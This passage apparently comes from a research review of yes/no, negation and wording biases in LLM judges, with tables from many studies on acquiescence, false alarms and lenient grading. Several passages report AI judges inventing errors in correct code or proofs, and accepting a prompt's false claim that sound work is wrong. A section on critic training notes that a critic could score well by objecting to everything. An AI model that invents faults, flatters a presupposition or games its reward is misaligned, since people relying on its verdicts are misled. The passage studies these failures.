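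It is simpler to leave out the neutral wording and treat "agree" and "disagree" as paired questions. The table's last column gives the acquiescence score (the average share of "yes" answers minus 50%), calculated from Braun's English counts.

| Model | First option, neutral (%) | "Yes", yes/no wording (%) | "Yes", agree (%) | "Yes", disagree (%) | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
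| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 59 | +13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 78 | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 53 | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 92 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 57 | −1 |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is almost neutral. Calculated this way, Braun's data also agree with those of Hwang and colleagues, who tested three of the same models. In both studies the two Llama models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans very slightly towards "no", although the Llama leans are much larger in Braun's data. By the same calculation, all five models lean towards "yes" in Polish, by 3 to 31 points. The results in German are mixed, from −7 to +17.

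The recalculation depends on how Braun labelled the "disagree" answers. The main table labels the larger count for most models as "yes", but the text describes these answers as inverted, which would make the same counts "no". With inverted counts, the English leans would range from −27 to +11 points. GPT-4o's results on individual tasks suggest the table is right. Under the table's labels, GPT-4o said "yes, I disagree" for 130 of 691 definitions and 395 of 646 other sentences, which makes it right about 72% of the time. Inverting the labels would lower that to 28%, even though GPT-4o scored 87% under the "agree" wording.

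Gemma answered "yes" to three quarters of the "agree" questions, so ignoring negation could produce part of its lean towards "yes". Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to fewer than half, so ignoring negation at random would push them towards "no". It could still have pushed them towards "yes" if they did it mainly on items where they answered "yes" to the "agree" question.

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, agreed that 661 of the 691 definitions were definitions but also said it disagreed for 681 of them, so it answered "yes" to both questions for at least 651. For the other sentences, it answered "yes" to the "disagree" question 635 times out of 646, which was correct. The model may say "yes" to almost any question that begins "Do you disagree", or it may overlook "disagree" only when the sentence is a definition. Both would give the same totals. Even if the lean is real, it could be either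 word preference or acquiescence.

The neutral wording may also be biased, because it always listed the options in the same order, and a preference for whatever comes first would inflate the first option's count. Three models chose the first option for 80% to 88% of the English items, although it was correct for just under half (1,679 of 3,394). Part of the shift towards "no" may therefore come from removing this error. Compared with the correct answers, the plain yes/no wording produced too many yeses from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and too many noes from the other three models.

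Most of the shift also came from one task, about liability in contract clauses. When asked to choose between "Cap" and "Uncapped", Mistral chose "Cap" for all 1,246 clauses, only half of which contained a cap. When asked whether the clause specified a cap, it said "yes" for 233. This task accounts for 72% to 86% of the English shift in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma. In Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, it accounts for more than the whole shift, because their answers to the other tasks moved slightly towards "yes" overall.

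### Headlines that are neither positive nor negative

The evidence in Lu, Zhang and Wang's *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looks stronger at first, because one of their experiments compares yes/no labels with neutral ones. They asked five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) to judge the sentiment of 213 news headlines while playing survey respondents with various backgrounds. The neutral labels were the letters K and L, and each meant "positive" in half of the trials.

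| Question | Headlines judged positive (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative? (K/L) | 24.6 | – |
| Is it positive? (yes/no) | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Is it negative? (yes/no) | 59.3 | 40.7 |
| Rating from 1 to 6, upper half counted as positive | 39.9 | – |

Across the two yes/no questions, an average of 32% of answers are "yes", a lean of about 18 points towards "no". That is nearly as strong as the lean of the 3B Qwen model, the most extreme in Hwang and colleagues' study.

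However, a neutral headline is neither positive nor negative, so "no" is the right answer to both questions. Suppose 24% of the headlines were clearly positive, 41% clearly negative and 35% neutral. A model that answered "no" to both questions for the neutral headlines, and called them negative when it had to choose between K and L, would produce almost exactly the percentages in the table without preferring "yes" or "no".

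A simple preference for "no" fits the numbers less well, because it should have pushed the share of positive verdicts clearly below the K/L figure when "yes" meant positive, and the share fell by only 1.4 points. To account for this, Lu and colleagues' statistical model adds a general shift towards positive verdicts whenever the labels are "yes" and "no". It estimates this shift at 1.15 in log-odds and the preference for "no" at 1.32, which on its own would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 21%. The two effects nearly cancel when "yes" means positive and add up when "no" does. Neutral headlines would explain the same asymmetry without a second bias.

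The prompts defined "no" as "negative" in one condition and "positive" in the other, so strictly speaking, a neutral headline had no correct label. But a model may follow the ordinary meaning of "no" instead of the definition, as Jev often did when Sun and colleagues swapped its definitions.

In the other experiment, the same models gave opinions on 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of responses supported the statement. This fell to 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. When they had to answer 1 or 0, support was 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 did, an average of 62.2%. The word "no" therefore explains at most a percentage point or two of the drop. Most of the drop came from having to choose between two answers, which made the models more likely to oppose a statement whatever the labels were.

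That is a lean against the proposed statement, which is closer to the opposite of acquiescence than to a preference for a particular word. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households that found the reverse in people, with respondents 13% more likely to say "yes" in a binary format than on a continuous scale. For models, the comparison assumes that a 6 out of 10 means the same as "support". If models give mildly favorable scores to statements they neither clearly support nor oppose, the scale would overstate their support.

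### When the model does not know

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) used factual questions with known answers, which avoids the problem of neutral items. They asked each question in two formats. The yes/no version might ask whether restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country. The multiple-choice version offers two full statements, one corresponding to "yes" and one to "no".

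For each format they calculate

Δ = (accuracy when the right answer is "no") − (accuracy when it is "yes").

A model that always says "no" has a Δ of 1, and one that always says "yes" has a Δ of −1. The negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

NBS = ½(Δ for yes/no − Δ for multiple choice).

If every reply is one of the two permitted answers and both kinds of question are weighted equally, half of Δ equals the share of "no" answers minus one half. An NBS of 0.20 therefore means that the model gives the negative answer 20 percentage points more often when it has to write "no" than when it picks an equivalent statement. Because the score is a difference, it also rises if the model leans towards positive statements in the multiple-choice format.

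Song and colleagues also sorted the questions by each model's knowledge. They let the model answer freely or reply that it did not know, which gave three groups: questions it got right, questions it got wrong and questions it could not answer. The table gives the average score over seven datasets, in percentage points.

| Model | Model knows the answer | Model is mistaken | Model does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
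| Llama 3.1 8B | +14 | +26 | +40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +11 | +19 | +28 |
| GPT-4o | +5 | +8 | +21 |
| Mistral 7B | −8 | −5 | −4 |

In three of the four models, the bias is strongest where knowledge is missing. Song and colleagues conclude that models default to "no" when they lack the facts. Mistral is an exception on average. Model size does not predict the bias, since GPT-4o has a higher bias score than Mistral but a lower one than the two other small models.

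GPT-4o's score combines two effects. On the questions it could not answer, it said "no" about 64% of the time in the yes/no format and chose the negative statement about 42% of the time in the multiple-choice format. So roughly two thirds of its 21 points come from extra "no" answers and a third from a preference for positive statements. Qwen, by contrast, chose the negative side too often in both formats, about 63% of the time in multiple choice and 91% in yes/no.

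Some of these "no" answers may have causes other than a preference for the word. Somebody who knew nothing about an author would sensibly answer "no" to "Did this author attend the University of Toronto?", because there are thousands of universities. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o first answered "yes" to a question of this kind. When asked to reason step by step, it named the right author, found no widely available information about attendance and changed its answer to "no". It seems to have treated missing evidence as evidence against the claim. A judge that did this would reject correct answers it could not check.

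On questions the models could not answer, the score averaged 21 points across the four models. It fell to 7 when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, and to 4 when the prompt let the models reply that the question was unanswerable. It rose to 28 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The extra option replaced 60% of Qwen's correct "no" answers to questions the model could already answer, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. A developer would have to decide what to do with the replaced answers before adding such an option to a judge's prompt.

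The effect of reasoning is less clear than the average suggests. In GPT-4o and Mistral, reasoning made "no" more common in the yes/no format. In Qwen, it made "no" slightly less common, and its bias score rose only because the lean in the multiple-choice format disappeared. Llama's score fell a little.

Changing the labels also helped. When the prompt listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options after the question, every model except Mistral usually leaned less towards "no" and answered more accurately. The options still contained "yes" and "no", so the improvement suggests that having to answer with the word "no" was part of the problem.

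### Why doubtful cases show more of the preference

Huang found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas, where the doubt concerns values instead of facts. The two wordings of a yes/no question tended to get the same verdict when the model had a clear view, and different verdicts when it was close to undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s), p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's view of a course of action is θ, from −1 to +1, estimated from separate ratings. The probability of endorsing the course is p₊ when "yes" endorses it and p₋ when "no" does. The pull of the word is m, negative for a pull towards "no", and s measures how gradually the answer changes with the model's view.

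Suppose an invented model has m = −0.4 and s = 0.4. If it is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the course 27% of the time when that requires "yes" and 73% of the time when it requires "no". If it is fully in favour (θ = 1), the figures are 82% and 97%. The same lean towards "no" produces a gap of 46 points when the model is undecided and 15 when it is fully in favour.

A test made up of easy cases can therefore hide a strong word preference. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unbiased on average in Huang's data, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it. According to the fitted formula, it looked that way because a pull towards the first option countered its pull towards "no". GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also looked unbiased, and its result is much stronger evidence of a lack of bias because 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it.

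### Attention heads that favour "no"

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares some authors with Song and colleagues' study, looked for the source of the bias inside the model. It used a task close to judging. Most prompts contained a question and a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?", and required "Yes" or "No". The models usually had high precision but low recall, meaning that their "yes" answers were mostly right but they also rejected many correct answers.

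Language models process text with attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Yu and colleagues suspected that some heads draw more on the word "No" in the instruction than on the word "Yes", whatever the question is. For each head they calculated

NAS = Σᵢ (aᵢ,Yes + aᵢ,No) · log(aᵢ,No / aᵢ,Yes),

where aᵢ,Yes and aᵢ,No are the attention that token i pays to the two words, and the sum runs over the tokens after the instruction. The first factor picks out heads that attend strongly to the answer words. The second is positive if they favour "No".

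In four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the total score correlated with the models' confidence in negative answers (0.36 to 0.63). Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped across general knowledge, mathematics and logic tasks, which suggests a cause that does not depend on the question.

Yu and colleagues then retrained the high-scoring heads, which narrowed the gap between precision and recall while roughly preserving accuracy. This is some evidence that the heads matter. But the retraining used only questions that the model had wrongly answered "no", so it would push the model towards "yes" even if the chosen heads were not the original cause. The standard instruction also mentions "Yes" before "No", so a head that favours the later of two options would get a high score too. When Song and colleagues applied the measure to their own prompts, step-by-step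 reasoning modestly lowered the attention score but raised the average bias score.

### Direction by model

If "no" were a general default, most models should lean that way on other tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, tests this on a wider range of models. Each prompt gives one or more premises containing a word like "probably" or "might", followed by a question about whether a conclusion holds or fails to hold. The published bias is accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose right answer is "no", the opposite order of subtraction from Song and colleagues' Δ.

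Of the 29 models, 14 leaned towards "no" and 15 towards "yes", and neither family nor size alone predicts the direction. All three OpenAI models leaned towards "no", as in Hwang and colleagues' data, and all three DeepSeek-R1 models leaned towards "yes". The Qwen 3 models leaned strongly towards "yes" at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, towards "no" at 4 billion, towards "yes" at 8 billion and towards "no" at 14 and 32 billion.

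The benchmark's four accuracy figures for each model make it possible to separate valid inferences from invalid ones. The lean in the table is half the difference between the accuracies, in points on the same scale as before.

| Model | Overall | Valid inferences | Invalid inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −12 | +7 | −31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5 | +18 | −8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −17 | −2 | −32 |
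| gpt-oss-120b | −16 | −4 | −28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −10 | +11 | −30 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −9 | +5 | −23 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | −30 | −23 | −37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +36 | +43 | +30 |

Among the stronger models, the lean towards "no" is mainly in the invalid inferences, where it can be defensible to answer "no" both when asked if the conclusion is true and when asked if it is false. Suppose the premise is that Savir might be at a party. The correct answer to "Is it true that Savir will probably be there?" is "no", because the premise doesn't establish that. The benchmark's answer to "Is it false that Savir will probably be there?" is "yes", but a careful reader could say "no", because the premise doesn't establish this either. This defence doesn't cover every wording, since "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" should get a "yes".

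The results on valid inferences are distorted in the other direction, because one of the five negated forms, "Does it not follow that...?", invites wrong yeses in the same way as "Is it not correct that...?" Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B all did at least 60 points worse on this form than on the other negated ones, which may account for much of their lean towards "yes" on valid inferences. The results for Granite and DeepSeek-R1 32B are easier to interpret, since each model leans the same way on both kinds of inference.

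The benchmark ran mostly with reasoning switched off, so it provides little evidence about judges that reason before they answer. In Huang's tests, reasoning usually weakened the apparent yes/no bias, contrary to the average in Song and colleagues' study. On the scale from −1 to +1, the bias moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the preference for the option printed last and left the word preference in place.

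Models do not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. The direction of the lean can also change between versions. Of the ten models in Huang's study, Sonnet 4.5 leaned most strongly towards the word "no" and Sonnet 5 most strongly towards "yes".

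## Asking whether an answer contains an error

Developers often ask a judge to look for mistakes, as in "Does this solution contain an error?" This question changes the judge's task in ways that plain negation ("Is this solution incorrect?") does not, although the two are equivalent if a solution counts as correct only when every step is right.

To look for errors in an answer, a judge has to go through its parts, and it may report a fault in any part that is sound. It can answer "Is it correct?" from an overall impression, or by comparing the final result with its own. Suppose a judge looking for errors wrongly objects to a sound step with probability a, independently of the other steps. It then rejects a sound solution of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a is 2%, that probability is 11% for six steps and 23% for thirteen.

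Invented errors can also make the judge look better at catching real ones. Suppose one of a solution's thirteen steps is wrong and the judge notices it 70% of the time. If the judge never invented errors, it would pass the solution in 30% of cases. If it also objects to each sound step 2% of the time, it passes the solution in only 0.3 × 0.98¹², or 24%, of cases, because in roughly 6% it misses the real error but objects to a sound step.

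The two replies also need different evidence. A judge can support a "yes" by pointing to one wrong step, which someone else can check, but a "no" is only as reliable as the judge's search for errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using models to check economic theory, warns that when a verifier fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made were unsuccessful.

Finally, the question may change what the judge counts as a fault. A judge looking for errors may report an omitted justification or odd notation even when it doesn't make the solution incorrect. The false alarms in *Theorist Toolbox* included mismatched conventions and demands for needless generality.

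In a test with paired questions, a solution that reaches the right result through a faulty step should get a "yes" to both "Is the result correct?" and "Does the solution contain an error?" If 10% of the solutions were like this, a perfect judge would have an inconsistency rate of 10% and an acquiescence score of +5 points. Neutral reviews lowered the acquiescence score instead.

### One solution, three wordings

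A train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. How long does it need for 240 km at the same speed? Here are two invented solutions:

- Sound: (1) 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60. (2) 240 ÷ 60 = 4, so it needs 4 hours.
- Flawed: (1) 150 ÷ 2.5 = 50. (2) 240 ÷ 50 = 4.8, so it needs 4.8 hours.

The table shows what happens if a judge accepts every suggestion or assumption in the request. It includes the positive question for comparison.

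| Request | Flawed solution | Sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | "Yes": a missed error | "Yes": right |
| Is it incorrect? | "Yes": right, with no fault named | "Yes": a false alarm, with no fault named |
| Does it contain an error? | "Yes": right, if the judge can point to step 1 | "Yes": a false alarm, perhaps because step 1 has no unit |
| Find the error. | Names a step, not necessarily step 1 | Names an invented error |

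"Is it incorrect?" suggests a verdict on the whole solution. "Does it contain an error?" suggests that there is an error somewhere, but the judge can still answer "no". "Find the error" assumes that there is one, so a judge that finds nothing wrong has to reject the request instead of answering it.

Agreement can also make a judge miss an error when the request presupposes that the error is somewhere else. If a developer writes "Find the error in step 2", a judge may look only there. In the flawed solution, step 2 correctly calculates 240 ÷ 50 as 4.8, so the judge may find nothing wrong and pass the solution without checking step 1.

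### Verifying code or looking for violations

A full test would use all three wordings on the same correct and wrong answers. None of the studies discussed here does that, but Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) come close in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C/C++ snippets and 435 harmless counterparts, and asked them to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them.

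Under both wordings, the judge filled in a field named "vulnerable" with YES or NO. YES meant the code was vulnerable either way, so a fixed preference for one word can't explain a difference in results between the wordings.

In the table, a miss is a wrong answer (here, a vulnerable snippet) that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a correct answer (a harmless snippet) that it rejects. The miss rate is 1 − TNR, and the false alarm rate is 1 − TPR. These terms replace "false positive", which some papers in this section use for misses and others for false alarms.

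| Judge | "Verify": misses (%) | "Verify": false alarms (%) | "Identify violations": misses (%) | "Identify violations": false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 79 | 6 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 68 | 8 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 87 | 3 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | 89 | 3 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 62 | 38 | 32 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 57 | 45 | 35 | 64 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 55 | 44 | 24 | 75 |
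| Mistral Small 3 | 34 | 81 | 8 | 96 |

Asking for violations rather than verification lowered the average miss rate by 19.6 points and raised the average false alarm rate by 18.3 points. Most of the drop in misses came from asking for violations, which raised detection by 16.1 points compared with a neutral request to decide whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Asking for verification lowered detection by only 3.5 points from the same baseline.

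The judges were also close to guessing. When asked to verify, they flagged 65% of the vulnerable snippets and 66% of the harmless ones. When asked to identify violations, they flagged 85% of both. The wording changed how often they flagged code but barely helped them tell vulnerable code from harmless code.

The effect may be smaller on easier tasks. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, plain negation shifted GPT-5's verdicts by only about 3 points. The two requests also set different standards, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. Code can break a guideline without being vulnerable, and the word "potential" lowers the threshold further.

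Even a correct rejection can rest on an invented error. In another condition, Shahriar and colleagues told the judge that a principal security engineer had written the code. GPT-5.2 then rejected nine vulnerable snippets that it had previously passed. Scoring only the verdicts would count all nine as correct, but GPT-5.2 identified the real vulnerability in only two of them. Its explanation was partly right for two more and clearly wrong for the other five. In one of those five, the real fault was that duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist.

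### Asking for reasons and repairs

A prompt can suggest that something is wrong without asking about errors. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), every prompt asked whether code met its requirement. One version asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the judge to explain and fix the code if the verdict was "no". Each task had a correct solution and a buggy one. The table shows misses and then false alarms on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

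| Judge | Verdict only (%) | With explanation (%) | With explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 26 | 0 / 59 | 0 / 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 / 26 | 1 / 34 | 1 / 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 26 | 7 / 23 | 5 / 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 / 57 | 7 / 87 | 6 / 84 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 7 / 36 | 15 / 31 | 5 / 49 |

GPT-4o missed few errors to begin with. The longer prompts eliminated those misses but led it to reject most of the correct code. All five judges raised more false alarms with the longest prompt than with the shortest, although asking only for an explanation slightly reduced false alarms in two models. The longest prompt required extra work only after a "no", so saving effort does not explain the rejections. Perhaps the mention of a fix suggested that the code needed one.

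Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% alleged faulty logic, often without giving a case where the code would fail. Another 14% added a requirement that was not in the task, 13% alleged a boundary error, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A stricter standard therefore explains only some of the false alarms, though it may matter more in other settings. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that judges rejected some working functions over matters other than correctness, and others because the functions used code the judge was not given.

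Proof grading shows a similar trade-off, with fewer missed errors but more false alarms. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, noticed that judges sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves and then passed the proof. To prevent this, they had an AI coding agent write prompts that target particular kinds of error. One prompt tells the judge to look for a counterexample to every lemma. Another, "Extreme Skeptic", makes "incorrect" the default verdict.

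They tried the prompts with the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 140 flawed proofs of Olympiad problems. For 137 of the proofs, at least one of twelve prompts led it to the error that another model had marked with the help of a correct proof. But with a single prompt, the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. With Extreme Skeptic, the strictest prompt, it found the marked error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs (77%), so telling the model to be suspicious was not enough to make it search thoroughly.

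Naik and colleagues also compared three existing grading prompts on identical proofs. With the prompt that required a strict check of every step, most models missed almost no errors. But that prompt also lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its TPR and TNR, by about 27%. If GPT-5.2 did not miss more errors with this prompt, its TPR must have fallen by around 50 points. The prompts differ in length, grading scale and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about errors.

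### When the request presupposes an error

A model may be more likely to accept a false assumption when the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests this with 25 prompts per wording on Minerva-7B, a small language model. When the question presupposed a falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model made 18 errors. When the prompt stated the same falsehoods and asked for the truth, it made between one and four. These results are weak evidence about current judges because they come from one small model answering factual questions, but "Find the error" presupposes that there is an error in the same way.

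Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, more directly compared asking whether errors exist with presupposing them. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. One prompt asked whether the text had any errors and, if so, requested a list. Another stated that the text contained errors and asked the model to find them all.

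The presupposition alone made little difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each listed about 0.6 more errors per passage, and the other four models showed no statistically significant change. But every passage had between three and seven errors, so the presupposition was always true, and the experiment can't show how often the second prompt would lead models to invent errors in a text that has none.

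Models also differed greatly under the neutral question. GPT-5.4 listed 7.3 more errors per passage than the human annotator, while Gemini 3.1 Pro listed 2.8 fewer. These differences are much larger than the effect of the presupposition. Some of GPT-5.4's extra errors may be defensible corrections that the annotator did not make.

Stating the number of errors had a much stronger effect. Yang told the models that a passage contained exactly a certain number of errors, which was either two below or two above the true number. When the stated number was four higher, the GPT and Claude models listed 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, but the two Gemini models listed only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

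In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when asked the neutral question. When told that there were six, it listed the same error and five invented ones, mostly about spaces before punctuation. Giving a number that is too low can make a model list fewer errors. In another passage, where the annotator had marked four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven when asked the neutral question but only two when told that there were two.

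Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave models a reason to believe the presupposition that an answer contained an error. They showed six models 14 hard brainteasers that OpenAI's o3 had solved incorrectly, each with o3's solution and a correct human one. When asked to correct o3's solution using the human one, all six models could acknowledge that o3 was wrong, and three produced valid corrections in more than 80% of cases.

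The researchers then swapped the two solutions, asking the models to correct the sound one with the help of the flawed one. In more than 60% of cases, the models accepted the claim that the sound solution was wrong, and they very rarely defended it. Fourteen problems are too few for a precise rate. o3 had also failed to solve these problems, so the models may have had little basis for challenging a solution that the prompt presented as right.

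*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on easier material. Its 200 problems concern trusses, frameworks of bars that engineering students learn to analyse. A simulated student submitted flawless work and asked, "Where did I make a mistake in my work?" The student added that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key had all reached a different result, and asked not to be told that the work looked right. When the work was flawed, the student asked only, "Is my work correct?"

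| Student's request | The work | Judge's mistake | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where did I make a mistake?" | flawless | says that it is wrong (false alarm) | 538 of 2,600 | 21% |
| "Is my work correct?" | flawed | says that it is correct (miss) | 30 of 2,795 | 1% |

The false alarm rate varied widely by model, from 1.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, 3.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Failure to understand the problems does not explain all of the false alarms. On problems they had solved themselves, the proprietary models still rejected the flawless solution 12.4% of the time, and the three open models rejected it 34.6% of the time.

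The low miss rate means that almost no judge agreed with the suggestion that flawed work was correct. It is unclear whether the presupposition caused the false alarms, because Apostolakis and colleagues never asked a neutral question about flawless work, and some of the models might have rejected it anyway. The student also applied pressure, and a conflicting answer key is a good reason for doubt. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to ask "Is my work correct?", "Does my work contain an error?" and "Where is the error?" about the same flawless work, with and without the claims about other people.

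### Locating the first wrong step

A correct "yes" to "Does it contain an error?" is more useful if the judge can also locate the error. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect solutions to school word problems and 2,077 to harder problems. The models worked from the student's solution alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's solution that they had first written using the reference. The table gives the share of first wrong steps the models located, for the school problems and then for the harder ones.

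| Model | Student's solution only (%) | With reference (%) | With corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18 / 10 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 54 / 39 | 64 / 44 | 65 / 49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 / 24 | 62 / 40 | 65 / 48 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55 / 43 | 64 / 50 | 64 / 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Math | 45 / 22 | 30 / 29 | 19 / 21 |

A reference solution helped most models, but they still named the wrong step in more than a third of the school problems. This suggests that the main difficulty isn't solving the problem. Part of the difficulty is matching two solutions that use different methods, which is why a corrected version in the student's own style usually helped more.

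Qwen, a model specialised in mathematics, got worse on the school problems. The corrected solutions it wrote often kept the student's first error and added false steps later to reach the right result. When the student had misunderstood the question, several models also tended to point to a step well after the one where the misunderstanding first appeared.

These models are now old. In Apostolakis and colleagues' tests, every model flagged the flawed work and named the exact wrong step in at least 90% of cases. But the injected error was nearly always in step 1 or step 2, so a model could often guess its position. When the error was in the second half of the method, usually step 2, the models wrongly named step 1 in 19 of the 29 failures.

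Every solution in Srivatsa and colleagues' study was wrong, so a judge that always reported an error would never raise a false alarm. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) includes a small test with both correct and defective database queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 15% of the 75 defective queries and flagged 5 of the 15 correct ones. Two other models flagged none of the correct queries and one flagged 47%, but with so few queries these differences were not statistically significant.

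### Training critics to leave correct work alone

Developers also train critics, which are models that find faults in solutions. A critic rewarded only for finding faults could do well by objecting to everything. One remedy is to train it on sound solutions as well as faulty ones, as *DeepCritic* (2025) does. To label the solutions, a model continues each one many times from every step. A step is marked as the first error if every continuation from it fails and more than half succeed from each earlier step. A solution counts as sound only if its result is right and more than half of the continuations from every step succeed.

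*RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic model for a correct verdict and for feedback that helps another model improve the solution. This should discourage the critic from rejecting a flawed solution for an invented reason, because acting on that reason is unlikely to fix the solution.

*ReCrit* (2026) puts an explicit price on spoiling correct work. It compares a solution before and after the critic's intervention:

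| Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | +1.0 |
| correct | correct | +0.6 |
| correct | wrong | −1.0 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |

Suppose a critic believes that a solution is correct with probability q, and that intervening would repair a wrong solution but spoil a correct one. Its expected reward is (1 − q) − q for intervening and 0.6q − 0.1(1 − q) for leaving the solution alone. Intervening is better only if q < 1.1/2.7, or about 0.41, so the critic should intervene only when it is at least 59% sure that something is wrong. The reward does not directly penalise an invented error that leaves the solution correct.

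Judges miss more errors when their training puts too little emphasis on them. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) compares several rewards for training a critic that labels sentences as correct or incorrect. During reinforcement learning, the critic got worse at identifying incorrect sentences unless the reward included a bonus for catching them and a penalty for missing them.

A developer can also check the errors a judge reports, without any new training. Jin and Chen propose running the original code and the judge's repaired version on the same tests, which can expose a needless repair. Proofs have no such tests, but the system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejects a proof only after a separate stage confirms the suspected flaw. It caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, whereas simpler pipelines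 accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones on pedantic grounds. A perfect score on only 10 invalid proofs is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 25%.

One of the system's three false alarms concerned a proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated definition allowed those entries to be zero, but the human expert had assumed they were positive, as is usual in that field. The confirmation stage could not settle the case because the system and the expert disagreed about which assumptions the proof could use.

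## Passing wrong answers as correct

Asking a judge to look for errors mostly makes it stricter. When the request is neutral, many judges are too lenient and pass wrong answers. *Beyond Consensus* measured this leniency in 14 models that judged feedback for beginner programmers.

Each of the 14 models corrected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and wrote comments on particular lines to help the students. The same models then judged all the comments. A judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the correction, the test results and the comments. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the correction, and label each comment "valid" or "invalid" with a short analysis.

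Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Their counts add up to 5,973 comments, of which 453, or about 7.5%, were invalid. Of the invalid comments, 362 made a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

Most judges had a true positive rate (TPR) above 96% and a true negative rate (TNR) below 25%, so they passed more than three quarters of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Newer models have since replaced all 14 judges.

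### Why accuracy hides the problem

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and 7.5% of the comments are invalid. Its accuracy is

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.907,

or about 91%. That sounds good, but a program that passed every comment without reading it would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught more than twice as many errors as most of the others, would score only about 82%. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy would reject the one that was best at catching errors.

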